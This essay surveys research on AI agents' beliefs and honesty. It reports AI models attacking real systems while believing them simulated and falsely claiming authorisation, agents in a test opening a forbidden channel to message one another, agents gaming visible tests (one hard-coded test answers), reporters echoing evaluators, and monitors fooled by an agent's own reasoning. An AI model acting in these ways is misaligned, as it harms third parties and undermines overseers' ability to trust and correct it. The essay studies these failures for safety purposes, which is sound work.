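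Whether an agent should check a belief therefore depends on the action as well as the belief. In Wang and colleagues' example, an agent has a customer's address from 60 days ago. It can reasonably send routine printed documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before shipping something valuable.

AMV-Guard finds the stored facts that an action relies on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and selects checks that might change the decision. In 640 simulated test cases, each repeated three times, it approved every safe action and no harmful ones. Its checks cost 34% less than those of a fixed policy with the same information. Running every available check let harmful actions through 24% of the time, perhaps because the tests included unreliable tools and facts that no tool could verify. However, AMV-Guard approved only 44% of the proposed actions, and a broader measure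 of harm was still 7%.

### Agents that audit their own reasoning

An agent can also look for faults in its reasoning before it acts. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SAVER, in which a model writes four lines of reasoning in different styles and audits two that differ in structure. The auditor looks for six kinds of fault, such as missing assumptions, circular reasoning and unjustified inferences. The model rewrites only the faulty steps and repeats the audit, for up to ten rounds. In one example, the model had guessed that an arena seated about 3,700 people. The auditor flagged the guess, and the model replaced it with the exact figure from a source.

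These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document:

| Method | Reasoning with no detected faults | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.9% | 38.3% |
| Debate between several agents | 36.7% | 43.1% |
| SAVER without the audit | 42.7% | 43.8% |
| SAVER | 81.4% | 43.7% |

SAVER's audit nearly doubled the share of reasoning without detected faults, but the answers were no more accurate. This is partly because the same audit guided the repairs and measured the results, so SAVER kept revising until its reasoning passed. The auditor also uses the same underlying model as the agent, so it may overlook the errors that model tends to make.

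Better reasoning could still be valuable when it doesn't change the answer, because a belief based on a source is more likely than a correct guess to change when the fact changes. But this benchmark doesn't change the facts, so the results don't show whether SAVER has that benefit.

### When an agent rejects its own belief

A designer also has to decide what an agent should do when it checks a belief and judges it unjustified. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that the agent shouldn't automatically drop the belief. An agent that keeps it shows what philosophers call "epistemic akrasia", which is believing something while also believing that one isn't justified in believing it. This isn't necessarily a defect, because the part of the agent that keeps the belief may be using information that the self-assessment can't access.

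Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that a reliable evaluator has warned the agent about. The reasoning behind 900 of them is unsound, and the reasoning behind the other 100 is sound. An internal signal, present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones, determines which conclusions the agent keeps. It therefore keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones. The self-assessment can't use this signal, but has a clue of its own, such as the result of a quick check on the inference. It judges the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps as follows:

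| Self-assessment | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Rejects | 57 | 44 |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but it rejects 101 that the agent keeps. Dropping those 101 would remove 57 sound conclusions and 44 unsound ones. An automatic rule matters only when the two processes disagree, and in this example the self-assessment is more often wrong than right when they do.

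The self-assessment is still useful, because 44% of the kept conclusions that fail it are unsound, compared with one in 39 of those that pass. Agolli recommends investigating the conclusions that fail and delaying any irreversible action that depends on them. If the purchasing agent's belief about the seal failed, the agent could keep the belief in memory but should check the stock before placing an expensive order.

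Agolli chose these numbers to show that such a case is possible. Without the internal signal, dropping every conclusion the evaluator warned about would be far better than keeping them all. Agolli cites evidence that probes can detect a model's wrong answers better than the model can when asked, but acknowledges that no study has measured a signal for sound reasoning. Sometimes the self-assessment is right, as in another of Agolli's examples, where an agent concludes that someone paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique.

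Training an agent so that its beliefs and self-assessments agree doesn't ensure that it will catch false beliefs, because it could learn to approve whatever it believes.

### Models that took real systems for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Two of the models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, repeatedly wrote that the internet they had reached was a simulation.

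Both had plenty of evidence against this. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident by itself, the copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified only about 1% of them as signs of the real internet. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%. At one point it noticed bot protection that looked like the real internet's, but one step later it was again fairly confident that it was in a simulation.

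The research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether its surroundings were real, then wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It interpreted 31% of the evidence from this period as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy that saw each piece by itself interpreted 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

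Fresh copies did much better here than in Jin and colleagues' experiment, probably because the errors had different causes. A model that misreads an image is likely to misread it again, whereas the Claude models' mistake seems to have come from a false statement in the prompt and the growing record of their own reasoning. A fresh copy that sees the evidence without that context could therefore be a useful check late in a long task. How often it mistakes fake outputs for real ones also matters, because a copy that called every output real would have scored 100% on the real ones.

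Noticing the evidence wasn't always enough to change what a model did. Anthropic edited Mythos 5's transcript just before the model committed to a harmful plan, then let it continue. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said the system might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. In Reynolds's terms, the model received and detected the evidence, but the fifth condition failed. The model abandoned its planned route in every run only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

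This makes it hard to say what Mythos 5 believed. Anthropic first reported that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but later concluded that what the models said didn't justify such a strong claim. The research model's actions depended more clearly on its stated belief. When Anthropic replayed the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It backed off in every run when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real, and in no runs when the statement was that the internet was simulated.

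Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, so the belief it needed to check was that it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. The model kept interacting with the company in 67% of runs with that evidence and 69% without it. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%. When Anthropic asked the model whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted the authorisation, it always conceded that it had none.

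A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. To avoid this, a monitor could judge the tool outputs before it reads the agent's explanation of them.

### Agents that confirm one another's mistakes

Other agents may not provide an independent check either. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) discusses a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a test meant to keep them apart. They came to believe that a scorer would inspect their transcripts to see whether they had solved the task legitimately. There was a scorer, but it did not check them for this.

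The agents formed the belief from their reading of the test's documentation and spread it by asserting it and agreeing with one another. They gathered some real evidence about the scorer, including part of the command that ran it, but none of it showed that the scorer would inspect their transcripts. Simon worked from published investigations without access to the full transcripts, and so couldn't determine how often agents challenged the claim.

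Some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys so that others could verify who had sent them, but a signature doesn't show whether a message is true. If every agent got the belief from the same document, their agreement added no evidence. A message from an agent that had seen the scorer open a transcript would have added evidence, because it would have depended on what the scorer did. So if another agent tells the purchasing agent that the seal is in stock, the purchasing agent should ask how that agent knows.

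## Can an audit tell whether an agent tracks the facts or only what the auditor sees?

An auditor who tests the purchasing agent also has to find out whether the pump seal is in stock, usually by checking a record such as the supplier's database. Training depends on records too, because a developer can only reward orders that some record lists as successful.

Suppose the database is right about the seal on 97 days out of 100. One agent always knows whether the seal is on the shelf, and another always predicts what the database will show. An auditor who scores them against the database gives the second agent 100% and the first 97%, although only the first tracks the shelf. If the auditor leaves out the three days when the database was wrong, both agents score 100% and the auditor can't tell them apart.

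### The camera and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), named this problem and illustrated it with an AI system that operates a vault's devices to protect a diamond. For each possible sequence of actions, the system predicts what the vault's camera will show, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences keep thieves out, while others let a thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that it still shows one. The system must somehow represent the tampering to predict that video correctly, so the developers want it to report this.

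They could add a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions using the model's internal state. They would train it on simple cases, where people can be sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. But two different reporters would do equally well in training:

- The *direct translator* reports what the model represents as having happened.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and reports that.

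The direct translator and the human simulator both give the right answer whenever people would. If a diamond is stolen in a way that people can't detect, the direct translator answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

More cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues think it is dangerous to depend on staying ahead of a system that searches for ways to fool its sensors.

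### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized the problem with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs whose arrows show what affects what, with separate symbols for facts, decisions and rewards. One diagram describes how the environment works, and another describes how the agent believes it works. A fact is latent for the developers if they don't observe it directly, and the reward can't depend directly on a latent fact.

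Suppose someone asks the agent for the value of Y, and the agent has observed o. Its answer y is

- *truthful* if Y really is y, and
- *honest* if P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′, where the probabilities come from the agent's own model.

If an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the seal is in stock, it is therefore honest if it answers "in stock", even if the shelf is empty.

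An honest answer can be false either because the agent lacks information or because it has the information but a faulty model of where it comes from. The paper illustrates both with football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and honestly repeats one of their mistakes. The other has linesmen who are always right, but wrongly suspects them of taking bribes and overrules them.

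The paper's positive result is that honesty and truthfulness coincide when the agent's observations settle the answer and the agent performs nearly as well as possible under every change in its environment. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implies that such an agent's model must be close to the real causal structure. Once the model is accurate enough to give the true value more than half the probability, the agent's best guess is always right.

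This links capability to true beliefs, but it doesn't show that capable agents will report what they believe. The first condition is also demanding. A purchasing agent that relies on a stock page that is several hours old doesn't meet it, because its observations don't show whether someone has since bought the last box.

### What the theorem rules out

If developers could reward an agent exactly when its answer was true, it would do best by giving its honest best guess. In practice, they reward answers that match an evaluator's judgment. Friedl and colleagues prove separate results for evaluators that do and don't make mistakes in training.

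The first concerns mistakes the agent can learn to predict. Suppose customers sometimes return damaged seals. After a return, the database shows the seal as in stock 90% of the time, but a usable one is on the shelf only 30% of the time. An agent scored against the database does best by answering "in stock" after every return, whatever it believes. The theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes like this, every agent that is optimal in training is dishonest.

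Random mistakes in the database do less harm. Suppose 10% of the entries are wrong at random, and the agent thinks the seal is 80% likely to be in stock. The database will then show it in stock with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the honest answer is still the most likely to earn the reward.

The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In training, the goals "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator will conclude" therefore lead to the same answers. An agent that understands the world perfectly but pursues the second goal is optimal in training and gives false answers later. A training method that doesn't favor some optimal agents over others may produce this one.

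The theorem shows that training may produce such agents, but it gives no probability, so it doesn't show that real training usually does. Its conclusion, that correct feedback on an agent's behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent, is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

Its assumptions differ in how much depends on them:

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Training is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training | The theorem no longer applies, so a method that somehow favoured honest agents could succeed |
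| The evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside training | Simulating the evaluator would be harmless, but the evaluator would have to be right everywhere |
| The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables | The problem gets harder, since the agent may represent nothing that corresponds to "in stock" |
| The evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world | The evaluator makes more mistakes |

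Developers have most reason to try to drop the first, for example by using information from inside the model. The positive result and the result about learnable mistakes also assume that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. The purchasing agent's orders change how many seals are left, so these two results don't directly cover them. The impossibility theorem doesn't need this assumption.

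### Rewarding answers that vary

The Alignment Research Center invited solutions to its problem and received 197. Its *ELK prize results* describes one idea that resembles Nozick's sensitivity condition. If two situations produce the same video but the diamond is safe in only one, the human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers. So developers could reward reporters whose answers change when the model's internal state changes, even if the video doesn't.

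The objection is that a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Its answers would vary a lot, but not with the diamond's location, and a reward can't separate them from answers that do unless someone knows where the diamond is.

Another proposal was to reward answers that help a second AI system with a task. A reporter could earn this reward by hiding a code in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Nobody has observed trained models doing this in response to such rewards. The Alignment Research Center wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so it counted any plausible way to fail as a counterexample.

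### Planting cases with a known answer

An auditor can also create cases where the auditor knows a measurement is wrong. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses one such benchmark, ImpossibleBench, in which the tests for a programming task contradict the instructions. An agent that passes the tests must have followed them instead of the instructions.

The auditor could do the same with the purchasing agent by emptying a simulated shelf, leaving the database at 40 units, and including a clerk's message that mentions the sale. Without the message, an honest agent would also believe the database, so the auditor could not use the case to distinguish it from an agent that only predicts what the database shows.

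An agent might behave differently if it recognises a planted case. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acting for different employees sometimes deceived one another, and those that wrote that they suspected a test were no more or less likely to deceive. This is mildly reassuring, but the result comes from 70 runs with open-weight models, and some agents may have suspected a test without writing it down.

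A more basic limit is that an agent could pass the audit by predicting what an auditor who planted the case would conclude. Training on planted cases therefore makes the feedback right in more situations, but the theorem still applies if the auditor would be wrong in others.

*Calibrating alignment evals* proposes also using planted faults to measure how often an audit catches a fault. Suppose an audit finds a fault in 3% of agents and never raises a false alarm. If it catches 60% of planted faults, the true rate is probably about 5%. If it catches 99%, the true rate is probably just over 3%. This works only if real faults are about as easy to find as planted ones.

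### Detecting tampered measurements

Measurement tampering means interfering with several measurements at once to make a result look good when it isn't. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets to test whether a model that can predict the measurements can also be used to identify which successes are fake. The detection methods had access to some simple examples with reliable measurements, but no labels showing which of the harder examples were fake.

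In one collection, the diamond is a "Diamond" object in a list, and short programs may remove it. Three checks look for an object that shines enough, an object that is hard enough, and the word "Diamond" in a description of the vault. In one fake success, the code removes the diamond but passes all three checks, because it leaves an equally hard rock and rewrites the functions behind the shine and description checks.

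Disagreement between measurements can reveal tampering. If the database shows 40 seals and a warehouse camera shows an empty shelf, something has interfered with at least one of them. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish cases like this from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where every measurement looked good. If the model represents partial and complete tampering similarly, the probe should detect both.

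This method beat simple baselines on the diamond programs, on stories about an AI system with a profit target, and on an artificial text-editing task. On the stories and the editing task, it did much worse than a classifier trained on the true answers. On the fourth collection, which asked whether a program that passed its tests was correct, no method made much progress. That collection was the closest to a practical problem, but the models also struggled to predict its measurements, which may explain the poor results. All the models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

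### Keeping tests out of training

An auditor can withhold some tests so that the agent cannot fit its work to them. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, but not the hidden tests, which combined those features as the written instructions required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. Among the worse cases, the gap between visible and hidden scores (measured at the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs.

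Most cases are less clear. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't in itself evidence of cheating, since the agent may have tried and failed to write a general program. Hidden tests show that the visible score is too high, but someone has to read the code to find out why.

For the purchasing agent, the hidden test could be an unannounced visit to the warehouse. Matt MacDermott explains in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* why it matters whether a developer trains on such a test. The example concerns whether a model is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended, but the arithmetic is the same for honesty. Suppose 10% of the available training methods produce an honest agent, and a test passes 90% of honest agents and 10% of dishonest ones. If the developer tries methods at random and discards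 every agent that fails, half of the agents that pass are honest:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

If the developer instead trains agents to pass, and dishonest agents can easily learn to do so, the share of honest agents probably stays at about 10%. Discarding agents that fail takes much more training, though. Only 18% pass, so the developer has to train between five and six agents on average to get one that does. Discarding also achieves little when honest agents are rare and the test is weak. If only 1% of methods work and honest agents are twice as likely to pass, about 2% of the agents that pass are honest.

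A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training than held back for testing. Warehouse visits may be one of them, because an agent can't satisfy a clerk who looks at the shelf just by changing its answers. Rewarding an agent based on the results of visits gives it a reason to track what is on the shelf, provided the auditor saves other visits for testing. A probe is a better candidate to hold back, since a model trained on it may learn to change its activations without becoming more honest.

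Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to get models to do better than their evaluators. They trained models to judge whether users' sums were correct, with a reward that sometimes favoured agreeing with wrong ones. Each prompt stated how easily the user would sway the evaluator. After training, when the prompt described a stricter evaluator than any used in training, the models accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without these descriptions. But three of the nine runs failed. The researchers also knew how reliable each evaluator was, whereas an auditor often doesn't know how reliable a database is.

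### Using internal readings to choose what to check

Internal readings could help when an auditor can't check every answer, but they may track something other than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods meant to get true answers from a model without human labels, or with labels only for easy questions. None was reliable on every test. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When used to identify true political statements, almost all of them sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth. Similarly, a reading meant to show whether the seal is on the shelf might instead show what the database contains.

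Even so, models sometimes have information that their answers leave out. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), testers altered models' answers while the models were writing them. The text was then more surprising to all 19 models, as measured by the probabilities they gave to the words, but almost none could explain what had happened. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model acting as auditor was better at discovering another model's secret when it received readings of that model's internals as well as its answers.

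Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal readings alone are unlikely to convince people that a model is misaligned, but that they can support evidence from behaviour. For example, they could show the auditor where to look. Suppose the purchasing agent places 1,000 orders, 10 of them for seals that the database wrongly lists as in stock, and the auditor has time for only 50 warehouse visits. Random visits would have only about a 40% chance of finding any of these errors. If six of the 10 are among the 50 orders that a probe rates most suspicious, visiting those 50 would find all six. The probe can be wrong about most of the 50 and still be useful, because a clerk checks the shelf for each one. The auditor should also make some visits at random, in case the probe misses some errors.

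### How this differs from scepticism

A philosophical sceptic describes two worlds in which a person would have the same experiences, such as ordinary life and Nozick's tank. No evidence separates them, so looking harder won't help. The audit looks similar, since the database may show 40 units whether the shelf is full or empty. But the auditor can go to the warehouse, and the agent may already have evidence that the auditor lacks. The possibilities are:

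| Does the agent's evidence depend on the shelf? | Does the auditor's? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An ordinary test can check the agent's answers |
| Yes | No | The agent may know the answer, but the auditor can't check it |
| No | Yes | The agent needs better information |
| No | No | Neither can know, as in the sceptic's case |

The second row describes the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the last two rows, even an honest agent can only guess, regardless of how it is rewarded.

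An agent might also have the evidence but no practical way to use it. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, one picks a random smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561. A model that had learned only this test couldn't report which numbers were prime, even if it were honest. A model that predicts camera images might be equally unable to tell real safety from tampering. Better tests for primes exist, and the author knew of no clear case where two distinct mechanisms can't be told apart. Still, the author put the chance of a general theorem that would rule out the danger at only about 20%.

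An agent rewarded for matching a database may have a reason to say something other than what it believes. The person in Nozick's tank has no such reason, although they are wrong about the world. Suppose the purchasing agent has read the clerk's message and knows that the shelf is empty. Its training may have taught it either to report what is on the shelf or to match the database. Giving the agent more evidence about the shelf won't show which it learned, unless the evaluator gets that evidence too.
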